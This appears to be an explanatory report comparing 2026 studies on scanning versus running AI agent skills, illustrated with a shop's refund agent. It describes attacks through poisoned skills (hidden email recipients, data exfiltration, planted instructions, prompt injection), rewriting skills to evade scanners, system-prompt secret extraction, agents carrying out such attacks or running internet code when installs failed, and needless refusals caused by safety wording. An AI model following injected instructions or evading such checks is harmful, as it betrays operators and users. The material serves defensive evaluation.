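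"Vulnerability" here includes malicious code, careless code and anything that could enable harm, such as a dependency with no fixed version. The severity of a finding depends only on its type, so the 5.2% is not a count of confirmed malicious skills. Collecting keys from a computer's settings counts as high severity, so the returns skill could have been included in the 5.2% if the model had not cleared it.

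A search for skills that would harm the user or the agent produced a much lower figure. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. A small model read each skill and picked out the five passages it attended to most as instructions, and a larger model judged only those passages. Two of the researchers then reviewed 359 flagged skills. They confirmed 131 as malicious, classed 80 as security testing tools and 27 as false alarms, and could not agree on the other 121.

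About one in a thousand of the scanned skills were confirmed as malicious. The scan certainly missed some, since the same method found only 11 of 21 malicious skills in a laboratory test (strict keyword matching found four). But even if all the disputed skills were malicious and the scan found only half of all malicious skills, the share would still be below 0.4%. One in twenty is therefore probably far too high an estimate of deliberate malice, although the studies covered different marketplaces at different times.

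Wu and colleagues examined why skills differ from their descriptions. They scanned 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry and found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of them. They then used fixed rules and a language model to assign causes to 163,754 mismatches, attributing 81.1% to developer oversight, such as poor documentation or leftover template code, and 18.9% to hostile intent.

The 81.1% is a share of mismatches, not of skills, and it includes about 8,000 that the classifier found ambiguous. Nobody checked the intent labels by hand. One rule treats sending an undeclared credential over the network as theft, so it could label the harmless returns skill hostile. Human reviewers did check a sample of the capabilities behind the mismatches. Where both reviewers reached a conclusion, the evidence supported at least 87.7% of the claims. The finding that many skills do things their descriptions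 omit is therefore much better supported than the split between carelessness and malice.

The best evidence on which attacks a scan without a language model can catch comes from Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*. Their scanner, also called SkillsMetric, combines five checks:

1. It counts dangerous commands and code fragments.
2. It compares the statistics of the text with those of ordinary skills, to find encoded content.
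3. It traces data flows.
4. It looks for unusual combinations of software libraries.
5. It compares declared capabilities with the code.

A weighted sum gives a score from 0 to 100, and the scanner flags skills that score at least 25. The researchers tested it on 2,000 ordinary skills and 266 malicious ones, most of which they made by inserting attacks into real skills. The table shows some of the results.

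| Attack in the skill | Samples | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of data | 28 | 93% |
| Code hidden inside other data | 28 | 93% |
| Dangerous commands in plain text | 29 | 83% |
| Running a script from the internet | 29 | 28% |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 42% |
| Destruction of the user's files | 11 | 0% |

SkillsMetric did well on most attacks that leave distinctive traces in code, but it missed every attack that destroyed files. Legitimate skills delete files too, as the returns skill does in its third step.

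The 42% detection rate for prompt injection comes from catching five of 12 samples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 72%. The figure also overstates how well the scanner recognises hostile wording, because the injections it caught contained blocks of code and the scanner flagged the code. These checks can find almost nothing in an injection written entirely in ordinary language. That is a serious gap for a refund agent, since a skill could include a plain-English instruction to treat every refund as approved.

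SkillsMetric flagged 1.75% of 138,133 real skills after scanning their main files. The highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools, which contain dangerous commands because they need them to function.

### Why scanners disagree

If the shop ran several scanners on the returns skill, the results might well conflict. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry. VirusTotal combines about 70 antivirus engines and services that track the reputation of web addresses. OpenClaw's own static analysis looks for dangerous patterns in code and text. Nvidia's SkillSpector uses fixed checks and a language model to look for excessive or undisclosed capabilities.

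For each pair of scanners, both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that at least one of them flagged. Of the 35,600 flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner, and only 468 were flagged by all three.

These figures make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is, because SkillSpector flags far more skills than the others. It flagged 32,856, while the static analysis flagged 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the static analysis did, their overlap would have been only 13.5%. It actually flagged 79% of the skills that the static analysis flagged. SkillSpector also accounts for about nine in ten of the skills that only one scanner flagged. The disagreement between VirusTotal and the static analysis is harder to explain this way, because they flagged similar numbers of skills but their overlap was only 6.5%.

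The table shows how often each scanner flagged skills in each group. A language model at OpenClaw assigned the verdicts "suspicious" (review before trusting) and "malicious" after seeing all three scanners' results and other information about the skill.

| Scanner | All 67,453 skills | 25,504 suspicious skills | 206 malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 6.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
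| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

VirusTotal flagged most of the malicious skills and few of the suspicious ones, while SkillSpector did the opposite. OpenClaw had expected the results to overlap, and attributes the difference to each scanner having "a different risk surface". VirusTotal checks whether a file resembles known malware, and SkillSpector checks whether a skill could do a lot of damage or does things it has not disclosed. For example, a skill that copied meeting notes to the user's computer got SkillSpector's maximum risk score of 100 because it used the user's login session. The final verdict was still clean because the skill disclosed what it did.

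Much of the disagreement probably arises because the scanners check for different things, but scanners also make mistakes. No human checked the ClawHub verdicts, so they can't show how much of the disagreement comes from each cause. Etteib and colleagues compared scanners on a sample that their own reviewers had labelled. Of the 65 malicious skills in the sample, SkillSpector flagged 13, a Cisco scanner flagged 10, and their own scanner flagged 62. However, the sample came from skills that had already been flagged, which favours their scanner.

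A second comparison also found little agreement. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared the results of five scanners on 27,111 skills that all five had examined. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but 6,032 of these were flagged by only one scanner and just 33 by all five.

Holzbauer and colleagues then took 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 review had rated as high risk, and used a model to check whether each skill fitted the documentation and code of the software project it came from. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. A command that looks alarming in a single file may be routine in a project for managing servers.

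That result probably makes the skills look too safe. The model saw only short extracts from each project, and an attacker can write honest-looking documentation. Two researchers checked 18 of the projects by hand and judged all of them benign, but with so small a sample, the true rate of suspicious projects could still be as high as 15%.

None of these scanners checks whether the operator allows what a skill does. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) reports 705 ClawHub skills that passed all three scanners and OpenClaw's final review but told agents to download a script from the internet and run it immediately. Many are ordinary installers, but common security standards restrict such commands. One publisher wrote 506 of the 705 skills. Taneja and Weber's company also benefits from this finding, because it makes a tool that checks agents' actions as they happen. Still,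 their distinction between scanning a skill and governing its actions applies to the refund agent, because no general scanner includes the shop's rule that refunds above 100 dollars require approval.

### Prompt audits

A prompt audit examines the text that the operator wrote and reports what is missing. *We Open-Sourced Our Prompt Defense Scanner*, by the developer ppcvote, describes prompt-defense-audit, a free tool of about 200 lines of code. It checks a system prompt for defences against 12 kinds of problem, including attempts to change the agent's role, injections in outside data and emotional manipulation. For most of them, it searches for phrases that an author might use as a defence. It does not simulate attacks or run a model.

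A prompt can easily satisfy the scan's rules by accident. In the published example, a prompt gets credit for protecting data if it contains a phrase such as "never share", or the terms "system prompt", "internal" or "instruction". The sentence "Follow the packing instructions" would earn that credit, while the shop's real rule, that the agent must not disclose one customer's data to another, would not, because it contains none of the listed phrases.

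The tool scanned 1,646 leaked system prompts from commercial products and custom chatbots and gave them an average score of 36 out of 100. It gave the lowest grade, F, to 78.3% of the prompts and an A to 1.1%. Only 37 prompts included an instruction to distrust outside data, the defence most relevant to a forged delivery note. Prompts for coding tools averaged 54 in one of the collections, while those for custom chatbots on OpenAI's GPT Store averaged 33.

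Custom chatbots made up 84% of the sample, so the results are weak evidence about agents that handle money. Some of the prompts dated from 2023 or 2024, and prompts that leak may be less well protected than those that don't. The letter grades also depend on the cutoffs the tool's makers choose. In this scan, any score below 45 was an F, but ppcvote's description of the tool puts the cutoff at 30, which would make the average of 36 a D.

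A low grade gives the shop a list of subjects its prompt may not cover. The agent may still be hard to attack, because the model's training or the payment system may already provide the protection. A high grade doesn't show that the agent is hard to attack, and ppcvote warns that a prompt can contain the right words and still fail. The refund limit is not among the 12 subjects, so a prompt could score 100 without mentioning it.

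### Reasons to scan before running anything

The strongest reason to scan a skill before running it is that running it can cause the harm the tester is trying to prevent. Kim and colleagues point out that a test run of an untrusted skill may read private files or make lasting changes to the computer. A scanner only has to read the skill's files. If the returns skill contained a script that copied passwords, a scan could reveal it to the shop without giving the script any passwords to copy.

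Scanning is also fast and inexpensive. SkillsMetric scans 142 skills a second, so all 138,133 skills take about 16 minutes. Etteib and colleagues estimate that the larger model's work on their 134,934 skills cost about 34 dollars. Holzbauer and colleagues paid more because they included each skill's surrounding project, but the cost was only about one cent per skill. By contrast, an attack on a running agent can take dozens of model calls, and the tester has to build an environment first.

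A scan with fixed rules gives the same result every time on the same files, so the shop can repeat it after each update and see what changed. Model reviews are less consistent. When Liu and colleagues ran their model three times on the same skills, 94.5% of the verdicts were identical, and rewording the prompt reduced agreement to 91.0%.

Repeating the scan is worthwhile because a skill can change after the shop has approved it. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub projects. A stranger could have taken over those projects and replaced their contents, and a scan of the old version would not have detected the change. People had downloaded one of the skills more than 2,000 times.

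An author who knows how a scanner works can also write a skill that evades it, so a clean result is weaker evidence that a skill is safe when its author is determined than when its author is careless.

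## Studies that both scanned and ran the same material

Several research teams both scanned and ran skills in 2026, but their tests measured different things. Suppose a version of the shop's returns skill tells the agent to send a hidden copy of every label email to an outside address, and the agent notices the instruction and refuses. A detonation may still have shown that the skill is harmful, while a runtime test of the agent has shown that the agent resisted it.

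### AgentTrap: the same attacks, scanned and then run

Zhuang and colleagues built AgentTrap from 91 malicious tasks and 50 benign ones. Ten of the malicious tasks use harmful skills from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by inserting attacks into popular harmless skills. In one task, the user asks the agent to email a status update to one person, and the skill's template adds an undisclosed second recipient. In another, the user wants an audio file transcribed, and the skill's script sends part of the transcript to an outside server. The recipients and servers are fake.

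Before running any agent, they gave the skill packages to six scanners.

| Scanner | Malicious tasks flagged (of 91) | Benign tasks flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco, fixed rules | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench, fixed rules | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench with a language model | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan with a language model | 50 | 4 |
| The researchers' own language-model review | 80 | 2 |

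VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the malicious skills in the ClawHub comparison but none in AgentTrap. Most of AgentTrap's attacks were new and pointed to harmless stand-in addresses so that they were safe to run, which probably also made them harder for VirusTotal to recognise.

Some caution is also warranted about the figure of 80. The researchers based that scanner's instructions on observed attacks and their own analysis of plausible ones, and similar knowledge went into the benchmark. Testing the scanner on malicious skills written by other people would be fairer.

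When run as agents with only a minimal set of tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 17 of the 91 attacks and Kimi K2.6 carried out 75. GPT-5.4-mini, the model behind the researchers' own scanner, flagged 80 malicious tasks when it reviewed the files for danger. When it worked as an agent with the same skills installed, it carried out 43 attacks and explicitly blocked none. The reviewer has instructions to check whether a skill implies unsafe behaviour, while the agent is working on a request for an email or a transcript, and the skill presents the harmful step as part of that work. A model's ability to recognise attacks therefore does little to protect it when it works as an agent and isn't looking for them.

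Zhuang and colleagues report totals for the scans and the runs, not how they match task by task, so the totals only set limits on the overlap. Cisco's rules flagged 26 tasks, so at least 49 of Kimi's 75 successful attacks came from skills those rules had passed. The researchers' own scanner missed 11, so at most 11 of the 75 came from skills it had passed. Of the 80 tasks their scanner flagged, at least 63 did not end in a recorded success against Sonnet. The shop can't tell from a scan result whether its own agent will follow a malicious skill.

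Agents resisted injected instructions and hidden payloads relatively well. They did worst when the skill changed system settings, planted instructions for later sessions or misused connections to outside tools, because these steps look like ordinary setup. For the same reason, a returns skill that quietly sets up a forwarding address may be more dangerous to the shop than one that openly tells the agent to ignore its rules.

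### Why a framework can raise both attacks and refusals

The researchers also ran several models inside full agent frameworks, while the benchmark controlled the tasks, the sandbox and the tools' effects. The table groups runs in which the attack was not triggered with runs that showed no evidence of an attack or a refusal. The last column counts only runs that ended in an attack or a refusal, and gives the share in which the agent carried out the attack.

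| Model and framework | Attack carried out | Blocked or refused | Neither | Inconclusive | Share carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, minimal tools | 17 | 30 | 42 | 2 | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 2 | 37% |
| Claude Haiku, minimal tools | 27 | 1 | 7 | 56 | 96% |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 15 | 1 | 96% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, minimal tools | 43 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 100% |
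| GPT-5.4-mini, Codex | 64 | 2 | 25 | 0 | 97% |

Moving Sonnet from minimal tools to Claude Code nearly doubled both successful attacks, from 17 to 33, and refusals, from 30 to 56. Both could rise because 42 of the runs with minimal tools had ended in neither. In Claude Code, Sonnet got further through the skills' workflows, so it more often reached the harmful step and had to respond to it. When it reached that step, it carried out the attack about as often in Claude Code (37%) as with minimal tools (36%). The runs with a clear outcome did not all involve the same tasks, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the framework seems to have changed how many attacks Sonnet encountered much more than how it responded to them.

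Haiku's rise from 27 successes to 72 is harder to interpret, because 56 of its 91 runs with minimal tools were inconclusive. If all 56 had been conclusive, anywhere from 27 to 83 attacks could have succeeded, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude Code made Haiku less safe.

*SkillHarm* (2026), a benchmark of 879 attacks through poisoned skills, separates the two effects by reporting both the ordinary attack success rate and a conditional rate. The conditional rate counts only runs in which GPT-5.4 judged that the agent had engaged with the file containing the attack. A shop needs the ordinary rate to estimate its present risk. The conditional rate indicates what could happen if a later version of the framework follows skills more thoroughly.

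AgentTrap's results for OpenClaw are less useful. OpenClaw worked unreliably with the tested models, and Zhuang and colleagues advise against treating its lower success counts as evidence of a defence. The outcomes in each of the two OpenClaw rows also add up to 100, although there were only 91 malicious tasks.

Zhuang and colleagues also gave Sonnet in Claude Code the standing instructions of an imaginary developer who hates delays. The instructions authorised destructive commands in advance and told the agent not to ask for confirmation. Refusals fell from 56 to 52, and successful attacks fell from 33 to 31. The researchers present this as direct evidence that a user's environment changes an agent's security. They may well be right, but a difference of four tasks is weak support, especially as they judged these runs from a fuller log.

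### Scanning and detonating 6,309 skills

Most large studies run only the skills that a scan has already flagged. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 66,157 ClawHub skills, ran the 2,473 that their scanner flagged, and reviewed the evidence by hand. They confirmed 627 as malicious, about a quarter of those flagged. On their benchmark, where half the skills were malicious, about 80% of the scanner's flags were correct. Malicious skills are much rarer on ClawHub, so a larger share of the flags there are false alarms.

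The 627 are almost 1% of the marketplace, roughly ten times the share that Etteib's team confirmed in their scan. But 552 of them came from two publishers. The other 75 are about 0.1% of the marketplace, close to the share Etteib's team found. By July, ClawHub had removed everything malicious from those two publishers.

This design can remove false alarms, but it can't show what the scanner missed, because nobody ran the skills it passed. Pandey and colleagues avoided this problem by detonating all but three of their 6,309 skills, whatever the scan found. In the scan, a Claude model read every file. In the detonation, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 used the skill in a sandbox, and another model, nearly always Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the recording. The table shows how many skills had at least one risk finding, which need not involve hostile intent. The table counts the three skills that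 never ran as not flagged by detonation.

| | Detonation found a risk | Detonation found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan found a risk | 978 | 1,653 | 2,631 |
| Scan found none | 708 | 2,970 | 3,678 |
| Total | 1,686 | 4,623 | 6,309 |

Some overlap would occur even if the two methods had nothing to do with each other:

expected overlap = 2,631 × 1,686 ÷ 6,309 ≈ 703

The actual overlap of 978 is about 40% higher, so the methods are related, but only weakly. Cohen's kappa expresses this on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The methods gave the same answer for 62.6% of skills (both found a risk or neither did), and chance alone would produce 53.9%:

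kappa = (0.626 − 0.539) ÷ (1 − 0.539) ≈ 0.19

Detonation found a risk in 37% of the skills with a scan finding and 19% of those without one. Skills with a clean scan were therefore about half as likely as flagged skills to show a risk when detonated, but a clean scan did not rule one out.

For malicious intent, the overlap was smaller still. Both methods flagged the same 11 skills, the scan alone flagged 292, and detonation alone flagged 33. An overlap of about two would be expected by chance, and kappa is about 0.05. Detonation reported only three kinds of threat, and Pandey and colleagues already knew that two of those kinds produced false alarms.

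The two methods may disagree because they detect different problems, so low agreement doesn't have to mean that either is inaccurate. A scan can detect that the returns skill depends on a software library with no fixed version, even if the agent never uses that library during the test. Detonation can detect customer data being sent to an address that the skill put together while running. The findings fit this explanation. The scan reported unvetted outside components in 703 skills, compared with one for detonation, and authority that went beyond the task in 776, compared with 182. Detonation more often reported harm spreading beyond the part of the system where it began (730 skills, compared with 526).

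These counts can't show how much of the disagreement comes from what each method can observe, because different models judged the files and the recordings, and the results were not fully stable. A second scan of 89 skills gave the same verdict on malicious intent for 84% of them. Using one model for both would have made the comparison clearer.

Pandey and two of the other four authors work for Metano Labs, which builds and operates the scanner in the study. The company benefits from a finding that marketplaces need both kinds of examination. No outsider evaluated the system, and the full results are not public. Human review of the flagged skills would be the best independent check, but it was unfinished. The authors read 140 randomly chosen skills with benign verdicts in full and found no missed threats, which puts a 95% upper bound of about 2.1% on the share of such skills that are malicious.

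### What a single session leaves out

Most of the 6,309 skills ran in one session. The scan found evidence that half of them could run shell commands, but detonation recorded such commands in only about one in twelve. One group of skills included a setup script that would permanently change the agent's configuration. None of the skills' files mentioned the script, so the agent never ran it.

Most of the skills also had no control run to separate their effects from the agent's ordinary activity. Pandey and colleagues instead ignored any process or tool that appeared with at least half of all skills, assuming it belonged to the agent. A smaller group of skills did have control runs, and in every one the agent ran shell commands and read environment settings without the skill. The recordings therefore could not separate the skill's behaviour from the agent's for those two actions.

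More attempts can reveal many more failures, at least when someone is attacking the agent. *SkillAtlas* (Tian, Duan and colleagues, 2026) collected records of attacks on agents with skills. Of 1,705 successful cases, 981 succeeded in the first round, 473 in the second and 251 in the third. Stopping after one round would have missed 724 of them, or 42%. But the attacker used what it learned in earlier rounds, such as the location of a script or a missing parameter, so repeating an unchanged task would probably reveal less. The library also contains only cases that people submitted, which affects these proportions.

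### The documentation and the commands

A scan checks the commands in a skill's documentation, but an agent may run different ones. Taneja and Weber measured the difference by having an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 follow the documentation of 39 ClawHub skills in a sandbox. They compared each command the agent issued with the code blocks in the documentation, and sorted the commands by consequence, such as reading a credential or running code from the internet.

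| Commands the agent issued | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copied exactly from the documentation | 2 | 1.4% |
| Reworded, but in a class found in the code blocks | 92 | 63.9% |
| In a class absent from the code blocks | 50 | 34.7% |
| Total | 144 | 100% |

Counting exact copies is a poor way to measure what a scan misses, because an agent can change a command's text without changing much else, for example by adding a version check to an installation command. The 50 commands in new classes matter more, because a reviewer who read only the code blocks would not have expected them. But all 50 were generic shell commands, and none belonged to a more severe class than those already in the documentation, so the differences in this sample did not make the skills more dangerous than they had looked. The sample was also narrow, because Taneja and Weber chose skills whose documentation contained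 at least one specific kind of action.

Their second experiment used skills that, like the 705 described earlier, ClawHub had cleared although they documented an action that many operators forbid. The agent had four turns to install each skill and confirm that it worked. It attempted a forbidden action with 23 of 53 skills (43%), and the researchers' control program stopped all 23. In an earlier version of the experiment, such attempts occurred with only 4 of 54 skills (7%).

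Taneja and Weber think the main reason for the increase is that permitted commands now ran. In a pilot without execution, the agent received no output, spent its turns checking whether its tools worked and never reached the installation step, so the low figure reflected the test setup more than the agent. However, they had also changed how they chose the skills, and they caution that two runs can't separate the effects. The new sandbox could also cause forbidden actions. In one case, an installation failed because the usual package manager didn't work there, and the agent then downloaded and ran code from the internet.

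Taneja and Weber combined the 43% with their estimate that 92% of the 705 skills were correct detections. On that basis, about 281 of the 705 would lead a similar agent to attempt a forbidden action. This extrapolation is shaky because most of the 705 came from a single publisher, while the experiment included at most one skill per publisher.

None of the 23 attempts counts as a break, because nobody was attacking the agent and it had not received the rules in question. They do show that a skill can pass every scanner and still lead an honest agent to do something its operator forbids. The control program, which is the company's own product, stopped all 23 attempts, but this is weak evidence of how it would handle an attacker, because the agent wasn't trying to evade it. When dangerous commands were rewritten using eight techniques, the program recognised an average of 52% per technique.

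### How much runtime evidence adds to a scan

Two studies tested whether running skills helps identify malicious ones. Lan and Xiao compared their system, Runtime Skill Audit, with six scanners on 50 malicious and 50 benign skills.

The system designs a test for each skill. Suppose a skill for tidying folders also selects certain data files "for review". A language model identifies file access as the part to test. The system then places a fake password file in the sandbox, asks the agent to tidy the folder and records whether the agent selects, reads or sends the file.

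| Method | Malicious skills detected | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, general rules | 0% | 2% |
| ClawScan | 2% | 6% |
| Semgrep, custom rules | 34% | 0% |
| Aguara | 64% | 14% |
| SkillScanner | 70% | 12% |
| SkillScanner with a language model | 98% | 90% |
| Runtime Skill Audit | 88% | 8% |

Runtime Skill Audit caught nine more malicious skills than the standard version of SkillScanner and raised two fewer false alarms. SkillScanner's language-model version caught even more, but only by flagging nearly everything. Runtime Skill Audit also reads the skill and uses scanner findings to plan its tests, so part of its advantage may come from that preparation rather than from running the skill.

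In the study's main example, the agent was supposed to run a script that prepared reports. It read the script first, found code for sending its own login file to a remote server, and refused to run it. Runtime Skill Audit labelled the skill malicious and the harm blocked. That is a correct detection in a test of the skill, but AgentTrap would have counted the same refusal in the agent's favour. The 88% can't be read as an attack success rate because it includes skills that the agent resisted.

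Lan and Xiao then rewrote 20 malicious skills over several rounds, keeping the harmful behaviour and choosing the version that best evaded the scanners. SkillScanner's detections fell from 20 to zero after one round, and Aguara's after two. Runtime Skill Audit still detected 19 or 20 in every round. This is good evidence that changing a skill's wording doesn't hide what it does. But the rewriting targeted only the scanners. An attacker trying to evade a runtime audit might make the skill wait a week or check whether it was in a sandbox, which the experiment didn't test.

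Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, measured the contribution of runtime evidence more directly. They gave the same group of language models different evidence about the same 140 skills, of which 80 were malicious. The F1 score combines missed skills and false alarms in one number, where 1 is perfect:

F1 = 2 × correct detections ÷ (2 × correct detections + false alarms + misses)

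| Evidence | Malicious skills detected (of 80) | False alarms (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Files and scan findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Files and runtime evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| All three | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Runtime evidence led to nine more detections and 16 fewer false alarms. With scan findings alone, the models were too reluctant to flag skills and missed 52 malicious ones. This may be because the scan rules mostly came from general malware detection, and the models took a lack of serious matches as a sign that a skill was safe. Adding scan findings to the runtime evidence led to five more detections and no losses. This suggests that the scan findings helped, but a five-to-none split would happen by chance about 6% of the time if they made no real difference.

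The runtime evidence also included explanations from Claude Opus 4.8, which ran each skill under instructions to skip anything dangerous and explain why. The Qwen models that made the final decision could read these explanations, so some of the improvement may come from a second, probably stronger, model having read the skill. To separate this effect from that of running the skill, the researchers could have given the Qwen models a written review by Opus without running anything. Each skill also had only one sandbox session, so nobody knows how much the results would change in another.

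### An honest user and a dishonest skill

Except for the attacks in *SkillAtlas*, all of these experiments assumed that the user was honest and that any attacker had written the skill. This is the right assumption for a shop deciding whether to install a stranger's returns skill, but the shop's customers can attack too. The refund agent could block every malicious skill in AgentTrap and still pay 450 dollars to a customer who claims a manager approved it by phone.

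## Using scans and attacks together

Suppose the shop has scanned the returns skill and attacked the refund agent with the skill installed. The table shows how to read each combination of results.

| Scan | Under attack | What the shop may infer | What it may not infer | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Kept its rules | The scanner found nothing it recognises, and the attacks tried so far failed | That the skill is harmless, or that other attacks would fail | Deploy with narrow permissions and save the attacks for later versions |
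| Clean | Broke a rule | This deployment has a weakness | That the scanner missed something | Trace the break in the log, repair it and attack again |
| Flagged | Kept its rules | This agent resisted these attacks | That the flag was a false alarm | Read the flagged passage, and check whether the agent ever loaded it |
| Flagged | Broke a rule | Both the skill and the deployment need attention | That the flagged passage caused the break | Repeat the same attacks without the skill |

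In the second row, the scanner may have been right about the skill, because a customer's false claim of a manager's approval doesn't involve the skill.

In the third row, the decision depends on what the scanner flagged. If the skill tells the agent to send a hidden copy of every label email to a stranger, the shop should remove the skill even if the agent refused 50 times, because the next model may obey. If the scanner flagged only the line that reads the label company's key, someone at the shop can read the script and clear it.

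In the last row, repeating the attacks without the skill tests whether the skill is causing the agent to exceed the refund limit. If the agent still pays 450 dollars, removing the skill won't protect the limit.

### What kind of evidence a claim needs

Yang and colleagues, who built AI-Infra-Guard, sort security evidence into four classes. The table applies them to the shop.

| Class | Where the evidence comes from | A claim it can support |
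|---|---|---|
| Signature | A known pattern, such as a software version with a published flaw | The label company's server runs a vulnerable version |
| Semantic | Working out what code or text means | The label script sends the customer's address to the label company |
| Behavioural | Interacting with the running system | A customer can talk the agent into an unapproved refund |
| Statistical | Many attacks taken together | Fewer than 1% of such attempts succeed |

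Their principle is that an assessment is valid only if it produces enough evidence for the property in question, and they recommend the least expensive method that does so. The principle is close to a definition, but it requires the tester to state the claim before choosing the method. For example, one recorded break proves that a customer can get an unapproved refund, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

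The shop can rule out some behaviours by reading the agent's configuration. If the refund agent has no tool that can delete files, no customer can make it delete one. AI-Infra-Guard's rule of stopping after one light probe rests on similar reasoning. Yang and colleagues also hold that behavioural weaknesses emerge only through interaction, which is too strong for behaviours that the configuration rules out.

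Such a proof requires a complete list of tools. The list should come from the configuration, because an agent can describe its own tools wrongly. No remaining tool may be general enough to replace the missing one, as a command line would be. The tools' code must do only what the shop thinks it does, and must not change after the check. The missing tool must also be the only way to cause the harm. Without an email tool, for example, the agent can still type customer B's address into a chat with customer A.

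The shop can get the same kind of proof for a rule enforced by code, such as a payment check on the refund limit, because it can read and test that code like any other program. For a rule that only the model enforces, a scan can confirm only that the rule is written in the prompt.

A scan finding can still justify a forecast when other people's runtime tests support it. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a secret 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, tried to talk each model into revealing the code, and 296 (82%) revealed it at least once. So if a scan finds a password in the refund agent's prompt, the shop should remove it without waiting for its own test.

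### Does protective wording predict resistance?

A prompt audit grades a prompt higher if it contains protective sentences. The grade would be a useful substitute for running attacks if such sentences reliably predicted resistance. Several studies have changed a prompt's wording and measured the effect.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of command-line agents, reports one of the largest improvements. The researchers put the user's task in brackets, told the agent to follow only the bracketed text, and repeated a reminder after every tool result. On tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable in them, the average attack success rate across five models fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The researchers did not adapt the attacks to the new wording, and they tested some models on fewer tasks with it than without it, so the size of the drop is approximate.

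Two prompts that contain the same kind of protection can perform very differently. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) compared five versions of an instruction telling a model how separators marked off the user's input. Attacks succeeded 21% of the time with the best version and 95% with the worst. An audit that checked only whether the instruction was present could rate all five the same.

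A precise rule can also give attackers something to exploit. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) ran 220,000 trials in which email agents decided whether to follow links. GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1% of phishing emails with one system prompt and 97% with another. Some of the best prompts told agents to compare the sender's domain with the link's domain. When attackers used the same domain for both, agents with these prompts lost up to half their ability to detect phishing. In 98% of the failures with a detailed explanation, the agent's reasoning was consistent with its rule. The shop would create the same weakness by telling the refund agent to accept any approval that quotes a ticket number, because a dishonest customer can quote one too.

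A longer confidentiality instruction can make a secret easier to recover. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave models a secret number, asked them for unrelated things, and trained a decoder to guess the digits from the harmless replies. Random guessing gets 10% of digits right. On Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder got 5% right with a one-line instruction to protect the number and 64% with a long policy. The proposed explanation is that the model avoids the value it is protecting, which leaves a detectable gap in its output. The attacker must know the secret's length and collect many replies from the same model beforehand, so this is an unlikely attack on a refund agent. Still, a prompt audit would probably rate the long policy higher.

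The research group F41LUR3-F1R57, or Failure-First, tested three models on six jailbreak scenarios, with and without a protective prompt. With the prompt, successful attacks fell from five to two on qwen3.5, stayed at three on Nemotron-3-Super and rose from four to five on GLM-5. The group calls the prompt protective for the first model, neutral for the second and harmful for the third, but acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant. If the prompt had no effect, a change as large as the one on qwen3.5 would still occur about a quarter of the time. On GLM-5, two scenarios changed from refusal to compliance but the total rose by only one, so another scenario must have changed from compliance to refusal.

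*IH-Challenge* (2026) gives better evidence that the effect depends on the model. Most of the added protective instructions it tested helped GPT-5-Mini. Most of them lost their effect on a version of that model trained to prioritize higher-ranking instructions, and some made that version less resistant.

Protective wording can also make an agent refuse harmless requests. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a safety instruction raised GPT-5.2's share of safe responses to harmful requests from 78% to 99%, but also raised needless refusals from 2.3% to 13.3%.

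Wording therefore affects how well an agent resists attacks, often strongly, but the presence of protective wording poorly predicts how an untested agent will behave. Validating a prompt audit would require comparing audit grades with attack success rates across many deployed agents, and none of these experiments did that. The shop can use an audit to find sentences to try. It should keep a sentence only if the agent breaks fewer rules with it and still completes legitimate tasks.

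### What a flag is worth

For a content scan, the shop can calculate how much a result should change its mind. The language-model reviewer built by Zhuang and colleagues flagged 80 of 91 malicious tasks and 2 of 50 benign ones. Suppose it has the same error rates on individual skills, and that 5% of the skills in a marketplace are malicious. Among 10,000 skills, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
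|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 440 | 60 | 500 |
| Benign | 380 | 9,120 | 9,500 |
| Total | 820 | 9,180 | 10,000 |

About 54% of the flags are right (440 ÷ 820), and about 0.7% of the passed skills are malicious (60 ÷ 9,180). If the shop installs 20 passed skills, chosen independently, then:

chance of at least one malicious skill = 1 − (1 − 0.0066)^20 ≈ 12%

This is the chance of installing a malicious skill, not the chance that the refund agent carries out its attack.

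The 5% is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. If one skill in 1,000 is malicious, which is close to the share Etteib and colleagues confirmed in their marketplace scan, only about 2% of flagged skills are malicious. The chance of a malicious skill among 20 that passed falls to about 0.25%.

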